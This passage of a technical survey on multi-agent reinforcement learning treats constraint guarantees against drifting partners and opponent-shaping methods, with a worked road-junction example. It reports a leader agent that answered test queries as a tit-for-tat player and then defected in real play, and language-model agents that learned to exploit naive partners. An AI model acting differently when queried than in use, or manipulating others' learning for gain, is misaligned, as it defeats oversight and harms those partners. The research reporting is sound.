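Each maximum is over states and actions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute changes in probability over all next states. A variation budget is an upper limit on the sum of these maxima. If the second vehicle at the junction raises its entry rate $q$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the first vehicle's chance of conflict on entering rises by 0.4 and its chance of a clear crossing falls by 0.4, so the transitions add 0.8 to the sum. The total is the same whether $q$ rises in one jump or in 10,000 small increases. Returning $q$ to 0.2 adds another 0.8.

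Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy for each episode separately:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r^k(\pi_k^*)-J_r^k(\pi_k)\big),$$

where $\pi_k^*$ earns the most reward within the limit in episode $k$. Suppose $q$ is 0.2 for 500 episodes and 0.6 for the next 500, with the earlier rewards (1 for crossing alone, −2 for a conflict and 0 for waiting). No fixed policy that is safe in both halves earns more than zero, so a vehicle that always waits has no regret against the best of them. Its dynamic regret is 100, because entering half the time would have earned 0.2 an episode in the first half.

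### From step sizes to a budget

A limit on how fast the second agent's policy changes is also a limit on how fast the first agent's transitions change. Let $T_1^k$ be the transitions that agent 1 faces in episode $k$, with the other agent's actions averaged out. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\lVert T_1^{k+1}(\cdot\mid s,a_1)-T_1^{k}(\cdot\mid s,a_1)\rVert_1&=\sum_{s'}\Big|\sum_{a_2}T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\big(\pi_2^{k+1}(a_2\mid s)-\pi_2^{k}(a_2\mid s)\big)\Big|\\&\le\sum_{a_2}\big|\pi_2^{k+1}(a_2\mid s)-\pi_2^{k}(a_2\mid s)\big|.\end{aligned}$$

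The second line moves the absolute value inside the sum and uses the fact that the probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$ sum to 1 over $s'$. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's influence as the largest ratio of the change in transitions to the change in its policy. This influence always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 at the junction.

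Suppose the second agent's action probabilities change by at most $\eta_k$ in total, in any state, after episode $k$. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, each changes by at most half of $\eta_k$ per step, so

$$B\le 2H\sum_k\eta_k.$$

Over 10,000 episodes, steps of $1/k$ add up to about 10, steps of $1/\sqrt k$ add up to about 200, and constant steps of 0.1 add up to 1,000.

The $\eta_k$ here measure changes in the policy, whereas a learning rate in code usually applies to parameters. The conversion is easy if an agent keeps a table of scores and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, because changing every score by at most $\eta$ changes the probabilities by at most $\eta$ in total. Neural networks have no such general rule. A trust region on the average divergence doesn't provide a conversion either, because the budget depends on the largest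 change in any state.

### How much to forget

Old data reduce noise but describe agents that have since changed. A sliding window keeps only the last $W$ episodes. Suppose $q$ rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over 10,000 episodes, and the first vehicle knows that it can't rise by more than 0.00004 an episode. To bound the present $q$ from above, the vehicle adds a 95% allowance for noise to the window's average, plus an allowance for the rise since the average episode in the window:

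| Window | Allowance for noise | Allowance for drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.002 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.200 | 0.214 |

When $q$ has reached 0.4, the average over the 1,000-episode window is about 0.38 and the upper bound is about 0.443. The vehicle enters with probability 0.226, so the chance of conflict is 0.09. The vehicle in the earlier example, which pooled all its data and made no allowance for drift, exceeded the limit.

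In general, a window leaves a noise error of about $1/\sqrt W$ per episode and a drift error of at most the change within the window. Over $K$ episodes these add up to about

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt W}+WB,$$

because each change affects at most $W$ windows. The two terms balance at $W=(K/B)^{2/3}$, where the total is of order $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$. For 10,000 episodes and a budget of 10, the window is 100 episodes and the average error about 0.2.

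Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, reach the same powers with restarts. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, clears its Q-table and visit counts at planned intervals and adds a bonus to its estimates to cover drift since the last restart. They prove that no algorithm can improve on these powers in general. Their proof divides training into segments and gives the learner an unrelated problem in each, so nothing it learned before is useful. In a simulated task with abrupt changes, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts.

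A third option is to give older data exponentially less weight, as *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) does. Touati and Vincent also found an error in the proof of an earlier sliding-window method, which three other papers had repeated. Those papers covered bandits (problems with no changing state) with rewards linear in known features. The repaired proof multiplies the drift term by a factor that grows as $\sqrt W$. The best window is then about $\sqrt{K/B}$, and the bound weakens from $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ to $K^{3/4}B^{1/4}$. An auditor who sees the stronger rate for a linear model should check whether the proof relies on the faulty step.

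### When nobody knows the budget

The best window depends on the budget $B$, which a designer rarely knows. One solution, from Wei and colleagues, is to divide training into epochs and run each with a guess of $B$. Exp3, an algorithm for choosing among options whose payoffs may change, chooses the guess for each epoch and favours those that scored well before. For a million episodes, their method for finite problems uses about 460 epochs of 2,150 episodes each and chooses among about nine guesses.

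When there is a cost limit, Wei and colleagues count an epoch's reward towards the score only if the epoch met the limit. Otherwise, the search would favour guesses that broke it. They also always add a small term that measures how safe the epoch was, so that small violations score differently from large ones. The search still has to try bad guesses, so the agent may spend an entire epoch relying on data that are too old. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) proposes a similar search over window lengths but leaves the analysis to future work.

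Another approach is to detect changes and restart when they occur. MASTER, a 2021 method by Wei and Luo, achieves the best possible order of dynamic regret without knowing the budget. But *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) shows that its detector is ineffective for training runs of up to at least 1.24 billion steps, so MASTER in effect restarts at random. Its regret bound isn't useful until at least $4\times10^{14}$ steps. In the same paper's experiments, methods built on standard change-detection statistics outperformed MASTER. For bandits with changing constraints, *Bandits in Flux* (2026) bounds dynamic regret and constraint violation without tuning to the amount of drift.

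### Bounds on total violation

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) gave the first such bounds for constrained problems in which rewards, costs and transitions all change. Its algorithm raises and lowers a penalty on cost, and periodically restarts both its policy and its estimates. The designers must know the total budget $B$ and a second budget $B_*$, which limits how much the best policy changes from episode to episode. They must also know either a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint in every episode, or how much the costs and transitions change between each restart and the next.

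Step sizes limit $B$ but not $B_*$. At the junction, entering stops being worthwhile when $q$ passes 1/3. If $q$ moves from 0.33 to 0.34, the change in the transitions uses only 0.02 of the budget, but the best entry rate falls from 0.30 to zero. A partner that repeatedly crosses 1/3 in tiny steps can make $B_*$ grow in proportion to $K$. Wei and colleagues' bounds don't involve $B_*$.

The table shows how each bound on total violation grows when the other agent's steps shrink at different rates. The last three columns give the power of $K$, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that $B_*$ is no larger than $B$. A bound with a power of 1 or more is uninformative, because total violation can't grow faster than $K$.

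| Method | What it must know | Violation bound | Steps of $1/k$ | Steps of $1/\sqrt k$ | Constant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, finite problems | $B$, $B_*$ and the margin | $K^{2/3}(B+B_*)^{1/3}$ | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Ding and Lavaei, finite problems | $B$, $B_*$ and the changes within each block | $K^{3/4}(B+B_*)^{1/3}$ | 3/4 | 11/12 | 13/12 |
| Wei and colleagues, linear models | $B$ and the margin | $K^{3/4}B^{1/4}$ | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
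| Wei and colleagues, linear models | The margin | $K^{7/8}B^{1/4}$ | 7/8 | 1 | 9/8 |

The last row shows how quickly such a guarantee can disappear. Dividing $K^{7/8}B^{1/4}$ by $K$ gives an average violation of

$$\Big(\frac{B}{\sqrt K}\Big)^{1/4},$$

up to constants. This shrinks only if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. Steps of $1/\sqrt k$, a common choice of learning rate, add up to about $2\sqrt K$. A co-learner can't use that much of the budget by moving in one direction, because its action probabilities would soon reach 0 or 1. But a single co-learner that keeps moving back and forth in steps of this size already makes the bound empty. With a known budget, the average violation is of order $(B/K)^{1/4}$, which still shrinks as $K^{-1/8}$ for the same co-learner. Even then, halving it takes 256 times as many episodes. Wei and colleagues also give a version based on convex optimisation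 that reduces the power of $K$ from 7/8 to 3/4 when the budget is unknown.

Some of Wei and colleagues' theorems guarantee zero violation, but only summed over all episodes and only if $K$ is large enough. The algorithm trains against a slightly stricter limit, so that its surplus in safe episodes offsets its violations in unsafe ones. For the junction, with a margin of 0.10 and a budget of 1, the theorem for finite problems requires more than $10^{42}$ episodes. The algorithm may perform much better than the theorem guarantees. In a simulated grid world that changed over time, it learned to satisfy the constraint, while two algorithms designed for simpler settings failed to.

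Ding and Lavaei also let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. They argue that a learner facing unknown, changing constraints can't expect to meet them in every episode, and that long-run balance is enough in applications such as matching energy supply to demand. Long-run balance is not enough when the constraint is avoiding collisions. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) counts only the amounts by which costs exceed their limits, and still obtains a bound of order $\sqrt K+C$, even when $C$ is unknown. Here $C$ is the larger of two totals over all episodes, one for how far the average rewards are from a fixed reference and one for how far the average costs are from theirs.

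$C$ and $B$ can differ greatly. If $q$ moves from 0.2 to 0.6 halfway through 10,000 episodes and stays there, the cost of entering changes once, by 0.4. But its distances from any fixed reference add up to at least 2,000, so $C$ is at least that large. Stradi and colleagues' bound therefore suits a partner that occasionally changes its behavior and then changes back. The bound also requires fixed transitions, so the other agent's learning may change only rewards and costs.

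### Bounds on a partner's policy

Radanovic and colleagues apply a limit on change directly to a partner, such as a person getting used to a car's autopilot. Two agents share a reward. The first knows the game and sees the partner's policy after each episode, but can't control how the partner adapts. If the partner's policy changes by at most order $T^{-\alpha}$ between consecutive episodes, the first agent's regret over $T$ episodes against the best fixed policy is of order

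$$T^{\max\{1-3\alpha/7,\;1/4\}}.$$

With $\alpha=1/2$ and a million episodes, the average regret is about 0.05, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are large, however, because they can grow as the sixth power of the time it takes for the effect of the system's starting state to fade.

If the partner's changes don't have to shrink as $T$ grows ($\alpha=0$), keeping regret sublinear is computationally hard, even though the agent knows the game and sees every past policy. An efficient algorithm that did so could also learn hidden parity rules from noisy data, a problem researchers widely believe to be intractable.

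Mao and colleagues drop the requirement to see the partner's policy or actions. They count the state-and-step combinations at which the partner's action changes. If this count grows no faster than $T^\beta$, where $T$ is the total number of steps, dynamic regret is of order $T^{(\beta+2)/3}$, which is sublinear for any $\beta<1$.

An agent can have low regret against a poor partner while the team still does poorly. Both papers therefore assume a "smooth" game, in which a bad partner can do only limited damage if the first agent responds well. The team's average reward then approaches at least a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. Neither theorem includes a cost limit.

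*A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) studies a different kind of drift, in which the game itself changes and all players run the same algorithm. The method converts algorithms that learn and test equilibria in fixed games into one for changing games. Regret here is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone in each round, summed over all $T$ rounds. For many kinds of game, it is of order $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ if the players know the game's total change $\Delta$, and $\Delta^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ if they don't. This could suit drivers who all follow one navigation app. The paper gives no guarantees against players who use other algorithms and leaves that problem to future work.

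They also explain why checking whether an equilibrium is still valid can cause large losses. To measure a difference of size $D$, a player must try another action about $1/D^2$ times. A single agent loses $D$ each time, or $1/D$ in total. In a game, each trial can leave some player far from its best response, so the total loss can reach $1/D^2$. For $D=0.1$, that is 100 instead of 10. The trials can also be dangerous. If the second vehicle has priority and always enters, every test of whether the first would gain by entering causes a conflict.

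Liu and colleagues' algorithm from February 2026, which doesn't see the opponent's actions, needs no limit on change in advance. Besides the number of policy changes $L$, its regret bound adapts to a second quantity $V$, the total distance between the opponent's policies and one fixed policy. The bound is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(VK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\}.$$

An opponent that changes slightly after each of 10,000 episodes has $L=10{,}000$, so the second term is useless. But if $V$ is only 100, the first term is about 200. The algorithm compares its optimistic estimate of the reward with the reward it received, and restarts when the shortfall is too large to be consistent with a steady opponent. Regret stays of order $K^{2/3}$ even if the opponent changes without limit, but only because the benchmark is weaker than in dynamic regret. The bound covers rewards but not costs. The main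 theorem assumes that the opponent ignores the learner's past actions, though Liu and colleagues prove similar results for opponents that react to them.

### When the learner causes the drift

In these theorems, the variation budget is a fixed number. But if the other agent reacts to the learner, how much it changes depends on the learner's updates. A designer may therefore measure little drift in the other agent while the learner's policy is frozen, then cause much more by turning learning on.

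Suppose each change in the learner's policy makes the partner change by at most $a$ times as much, and each change by the partner makes the learner change by at most $b$ times as much. If the partner would have changed by a total of $E$ on its own, reactions raise this to at most about

$$\frac{E}{1-ab},$$

provided that $ab<1$. With $a=b=0.5$ the total rises by a third, and with $a=b=0.9$ it is more than five times as large. At the junction, two vehicles that each enter as often as the limit allows have $ab=1$ along their cycle, and the formula gives no bound. They alternate between entry rates of 0.2 and 0.5 forever. Each uses 0.6 of the other's transition budget in every episode, or about 6,000 over 10,000 episodes.

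Restarts can make this worse. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm resets the policy so that every action is equally likely, so at the junction the agent suddenly enters half the time. If the partner reacts to each reset with a change of size $\rho$, every block of data contains a change of that size. The drift term in the bound is then at least about $\rho$ per episode, whatever the block length.

Radanovic and colleagues were concerned that people might respond badly to sudden jumps in the learner's policy. Their method averages the recommendations from windows of every length from one episode up to a maximum, so the policy changes gradually. This gives the partner less to react to, but the regret theorem still assumes the limit on the partner's changes.

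A step limit in the partner's code avoids the circularity because it caps the size of every reaction, whatever caused it. A budget estimated from past behaviour does not impose such a cap.

### Separated learning speeds

Designers who control both learners can make one much faster than the other. The fast learner then nearly finishes adapting before the slow one has changed much, so it looks to the slow learner like an agent with a nearly fixed rule for responding. Brorholt and colleagues trained the cars in an extreme version of this, where each car stopped learning before the next one started.

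This works only if $q$ changes slowly relative to how fast the first vehicle updates its estimate of $q$. Suppose the estimate is a running average that gives each new observation a weight of 0.01. If $q$ rises by 0.0001 an episode, the estimate lags by about 0.01. If $q$ rises by 0.001 an episode, the lag is 0.1, half of the original rate of 0.2. Both speeds can also shrink over time. If the weight is $k^{-0.6}$ and $q$ moves in steps of $1/k$, the lag is about $k^{-0.4}$, which is 0.025 after 10,000 episodes and keeps falling. If both shrink at the same rate, the lag doesn't disappear.

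The method has practical limits. One learner has to be slower, and competing companies may each want the faster one. If each of five learners must be ten times slower than the one before, the slowest learns 10,000 times more slowly than the fastest. A small step by the slow learner can also cause a large response, as when $q$ passes 1/3 and the best entry rate drops from 0.30 to zero. The slow learner may also still cycle, but at a slower pace.

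### One sudden change

A small total budget doesn't rule out a large change in a single episode. Ding and Lavaei note that if the environment switches $S$ times and is otherwise constant, all their budgets are at most of order $SH$. A million episodes with one switch therefore count as almost stationary, even if the switch is very dangerous.

Suppose the second vehicle keeps to $q=0.2$ for a long time and then starts entering every time. The first vehicle uses the 1,000-episode window with its allowance of 0.063, so it enters with probability 0.38 when the switch happens. In the first episode after the switch, the chance of conflict is 0.38, almost four times the limit. While the window fills with new data over the next 1,000 episodes, the vehicle can expect about 175 conflicts, compared with the 100 that the limit allows. Over a million episodes, the 75 extra conflicts raise the average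 by less than 0.0001.

A cap on the size of each change would rule out this jump, and the first vehicle could then choose an allowance that keeps every episode within the limit with high probability. But a cap derived from a co-learner's step sizes covers only its training updates, not a software release in which the manufacturer replaces the whole policy at once.

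## Predicting and influencing how the others learn

Slow-drift bounds treat another agent's learning as a disturbance of limited size. A designer who knows how the other agent learns can instead predict its next update. The designer's agent can also choose its own behaviour to steer that update in its favour. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the agents' interests partly agree. Most of this work aims at higher reward, so an auditor has to check separately whether each method respects a cost limit.

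### The LOLA update

An ordinary gradient learner, called "naive" in this literature, improves its expected reward $J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ as if the other agent's parameter $\theta_2$ were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA for short, that instead improves the reward agent 1 would get after agent 2's next naive update:

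$$J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial\theta_2}.$$

For a small update, this is approximately $J_1+\Delta\theta_2\,\partial J_1/\partial\theta_2$. The update $\Delta\theta_2$ itself depends on $\theta_1$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_1}}_{\text{naive}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial^2 J_1}{\partial\theta_1\partial\theta_2}\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{anticipation}}+\underbrace{\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial\theta_1\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_2}}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

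The anticipation term allows for where agent 2 is about to be. The shaping term measures how agent 1 can change the update itself. At the junction, with the earlier rewards, $J_1=p(1-3q)$ and $J_2=q(1-3p)$. If both vehicles enter with probability 0.2 and $\eta=0.1$, the first vehicle's terms are:

| Term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $1-3q$ | 0.40 |
| Anticipation | $-3\eta(1-3p)$ | −0.12 |
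| Shaping | $9\eta p$ | 0.18 |

The shaping term is positive because when the first vehicle enters more often, the second gains less from entering and so learns to enter less. Foerster and colleagues leave out the anticipation term, so their gradient is 0.58 instead of 0.40. With a step size of 0.1, the first vehicle's entry rate rises to 0.258, compared with 0.24 for a naive learner.

If the second vehicle keeps learning naively, after ten updates it never enters and the first, the shaping vehicle, always does. Conflicts have then stopped. During those updates, however, the chance of conflict peaks at 0.112, above the limit of 0.10, which the LOLA objective does not include.

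Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. When one LOLA learner met one naive learner, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than the average for two naive learners. In matching pennies, LOLA learners settled at the equilibrium, whereas naive learners cycle.

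In these experiments, each agent had the other's exact parameters. In a harder game, two players collect coloured coins, and if one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from observed actions.

### When both agents use LOLA

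LOLA's prediction is wrong if the other agent also uses LOLA. At the junction, each vehicle then enters more often partly to discourage the other. Two vehicles that start at the same rate settle where $1-3p+9\eta p=0$, or

$$p=\frac{1}{3-9\eta},$$

which is about 0.476 for $\eta=0.1$. The chance of conflict is 0.23, more than twice the limit, and each vehicle loses about 0.20 per episode. Two naive learners would settle at 1/3, where the chance of conflict is 0.11 and the average reward is zero.

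In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) call such behaviour "arrogant". In their example, two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and choose pedal forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses are $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$. Naive learners can converge to any point on the line $x+y=1$, where the losses add up to zero. With all three terms and a rate of 0.1, LOLA learners converge to points where $x+y=4/3$, and their combined loss rises to 0.89.

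The shaping term causes the problem, since it doesn't vanish where the naive gradients do. Removing it leaves LookAhead, which Letcher and colleagues prove converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. A stable fixed point is roughly a point where the naive gradients are zero and small disturbances don't push the agents away. But LookAhead learners mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because they no longer try to influence each other.

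Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) keeps the shaping term but gives it a variable weight. When the shaping term opposes the LookAhead update, SOS lowers the weight until the combined step still points the same way as LookAhead's. It also shrinks the weight towards zero near a fixed point. SOS has the same local convergence guarantee as LookAhead, and in experiments it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

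Even so, convergence doesn't make the junction safe. Two SOS vehicles that start at identical rates and take small steps settle at 1/3, as naive learners do, so they still exceed the limit.

Another possible repair is to correct the false prediction. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that the other agent uses LOLA, a third-order agent assumes that the other uses second-order LOLA, and so on. If these updates converge as the order rises, each agent's prediction matches what the other does. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that they may not. In the tandem game with a rate of 1, a measure of the mismatch was 128 for LOLA, 512 for third-order LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA.

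COLA therefore trains two neural networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to output a pair of updates that are consistent with each other. With losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ to be minimised, they should satisfy

$$f_1=-\alpha\nabla_1L_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2),\qquad f_2=-\alpha\nabla_2L_2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2).$$

In the tandem game, this reduced the mismatch almost to zero. COLA also converged over a wider range of rates than LOLA. But Willi and colleagues prove that even perfectly consistent updates can move agents away from a stable fixed point, so inconsistency wasn't the cause of that failure, contrary to what earlier researchers had suspected.

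### Learning from a whole sequence of updates

LOLA looks only one update ahead, but influence may take longer to have an effect. An agent that cooperates now may get less reward in this episode but teach a naive partner to cooperate in the next four. Model-free opponent shaping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, accounts for such delayed effects by treating the partner's learning as part of a larger game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes this game as one whose state contains every agent's parameters and in which each move sets the shaping agent's policy for one episode. The other agents update before the next episode begins. The shaping agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward over the whole sequence, without differentiating through anyone's update. A later method, SHAPER, does this with a single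 recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

Learning-aware policy gradients (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) also extend the learning problem over several of the partner's updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises Meulemans and colleagues' explanation of why this can produce cooperation. The most profitable strategy against a naive learner is extortion, which rewards the learner for cooperating more while keeping the larger share. When two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training therefore needs both kinds of partner, because an agent learns to shape its partner's learning by playing naive learners, and learns to cooperate by playing other agents that do the same.

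Advantage Alignment avoids both imagined updates and long sequences. It changes the advantages that the agent learns from. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula, which for two agents is

$$A_1^*(s_t,a_t)=A_1(s_t,a_t)+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_1(s_k,a_k)\Big)A_2(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for agent 1 so far, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a favour to agent 2 has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the sum is 2, the modified advantage is $-0.5+0.9=0.4$, and agent 1 learns to do the favour more often. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −1.4, and agent 1 learns to withhold the favour, so its overall behaviour resembles tit-for-tat.

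Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. Self-interest and the common good hardly conflicted under the original settings, so the researchers multiplied the effectiveness of that spending by 70. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Climate risk affected the agents through their losses, but they did not have to keep it below any limit.

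### Cooperation without a model of the other learner

Weis and colleagues found that agents can learn to shape each other without any of this machinery. They trained sequence models, networks that read the whole history of an episode, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, and had to work out from the opponent's moves which kind it was facing. The agents converged to cooperation with two learning algorithms, in ten runs of each. They converged to mutual defection if they could see at the start who the opponent was, or if they trained only against each other.

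To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the effect in stages. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one and switch to the best response within an episode. When they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned extortion. Two extortionate agents trained against each other became more cooperative, both within episodes and from one update to the next.

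The frozen agent matters for audits because freezing an agent's weights doesn't protect it from shaping. The frozen agent's rule is the same in every episode, so in the terms used earlier it reacts without learning, and a single-agent proof can treat it as fixed. But the new agent could still exploit how the frozen agent adapts within each episode.

### The same influence used for exploitation

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping between language-model agents in October 2025, using copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other was a shaper that updated only after five such episodes, and it also saw a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average rewards per round after training:

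| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt, where the best outcome needs both players | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped. Against partners with three other starting policies, the shaper averaged 3.97. The naive partner got far less than the 1.00 it could have secured by always defecting, a loss that the payoff floors described earlier would have prevented. In the last two games, the same training method made both agents better off because the shaper's incentives were different.

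Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that the extra information alone wasn't responsible by giving a naive learner a summary of the current episode. It didn't achieve the same result. The experiments used one small model that could answer only with fixed action labels, so they don't show how shaping would work through conversation.

Lee, Wang and colleagues learned the update rule itself in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026). Their system, DUOS, trains a network that takes an agent's own experience as input after each match and outputs changes to its policy. Training rewards the network for the agent's return over 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners and simple fixed players. A later stage adds opponents trained to exploit it. In use, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen.

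In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds, but DUOS exploited a naive learner. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner had therefore learned to cooperate because DUOS changed its policy during the original matches.

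DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, but only the fifth-highest in the stag hunt. In the coin game, its rule reduced to ordinary policy-gradient learning and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues left out two earlier methods, Advantage Alignment and *LOQA* (2024), because they couldn't reproduce the published results. LOQA shapes through estimates of the other agent's action values.

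The most worrying result for safety came from the game of Chicken. SHAPER and model-free opponent shaping had learned to drive straight, which works against a naive learner that gives way. DUOS didn't give way, so most of their encounters with it ended in a crash. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two methods had learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive learners. A shaper that does very well against one kind of partner can therefore be dangerous with another.

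Cooperation isn't always safe either. In these games it means that the players earn more together, so two sellers who learn to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

### Leaders and followers

Shaping methods usually influence a partner that is still learning. In a Stackelberg game, by contrast, one agent (the leader) commits to a policy, and the other (the follower) then adapts to it completely. If the leader chooses the best policy given that response, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. At the junction, a vehicle that commits to entering every time is a successful leader, because the other vehicle's best response is to wait.

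Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) prove in *Oracles & Followers* that a natural way to train a leader can fail. The method lets the follower play its best response immediately and applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the result. Their example is a repeated dilemma in which the leader receives 0 if both cooperate, −1 if only the leader defects, −2 if only the follower defects and −3 if both do. The leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, which leads the follower to always cooperate and gives the leader 0 a round.

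The leader never has to carry out its threat against a follower that always cooperates, so it collects no data on what retaliation achieves. The leader sees the follower defect only when its own policy isn't tit-for-tat. In those episodes the follower keeps defecting whatever the leader does next, so forgiving earns −2 and retaliating −3. Both Q-learning and policy gradients therefore teach the leader to forgive. The follower's best response is then to defect every time, and the leader gets −2. In Gerstgrasser and Parkes's proof, learning settles on the wrong policy, although they say it "diverges".

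Their remedy is to begin each episode with the follower asking how the leader would act in each possible situation. These questions count as steps in the episode, so the leader can learn that answering "defect after a defection" leads to cooperation. With a follower trained in advance to respond to any set of answers, the leader reached or came close to the best possible reward in 12 repeated games after about 50,000 steps. An earlier method reportedly achieved similar results after 1.28 billion steps.

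The leader must behave in real play as it did when answering questions. In one experiment, Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave the leader an extra input that distinguished questions from real play. The leader learned to answer as if it played tit-for-tat and then to defect in every round of real play.

### Adding cost limits

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) presents the only method in this section with explicit cost limits, a leader–follower method for driving. The leader chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, given the follower's best response, and both choose only actions whose estimated cost is within a limit. In a simulated motorway merge, the trained vehicles had no collisions, while vehicles trained with a similar method without cost limits collided about 10% of the time. At an unsignalled intersection,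 the version for continuous actions was slightly safer than MACPO.

The proof shows only that the estimates of *reward* converge. It assumes that a safe action always exists and that the agents try every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition requires the agents to try dangerous actions too. Until the cost estimates are accurate, an action that passes the check may still cause a collision.

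None of the theorems behind these methods bounds a cost while the agents learn:

| Method | What it needs to know about the others | What its theory establishes |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters or estimates of them, rewards and learning rule | Nothing general; it can leave an equilibrium |
| LookAhead and SOS | The same | Convergence from nearby to a stable fixed point |
| COLA | The same | Convergence at more learning rates than LOLA in one simple game |
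| In-context inference | Moves in the current episode | Properties of the point where training settles, for one of its two algorithms |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes | The follower's best response | The optimal policy in the enlarged problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Zheng and Gu | The follower's estimated rewards and costs | Reward estimates converge |

A designer could still use a prediction to enforce a limit directly. Suppose both vehicles enter with probability 0.2, and the first predicts that the second will take a naive step of size 0.1. The second vehicle's probability would rise to 0.24, so the first can enter with probability at most $0.10/0.24\approx0.417$ in the next episode. Without the prediction, it would have chosen 0.5 and exceeded the limit.

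If the second vehicle uses LOLA, its rate rises to 0.258 and the chance of conflict is 0.107, so the prediction has reduced the violation but not prevented it. If the designer knows only that the second vehicle's rate can't rise by more than 0.06 per update, the first vehicle must keep its entry rate to at most $0.10/0.26\approx0.385$. This rate is slightly lower, but it keeps the next episode within the limit under either learning rule.

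## Testing a guarantee against learners and monitoring it in use

A cap of 0.06 on the second vehicle's next update protects the first vehicle only if the update actually stays within it. Designers can check assumptions like this by testing the system before release and monitoring it afterwards, but both methods must account for partners that are still learning.

### Tests with learning partners

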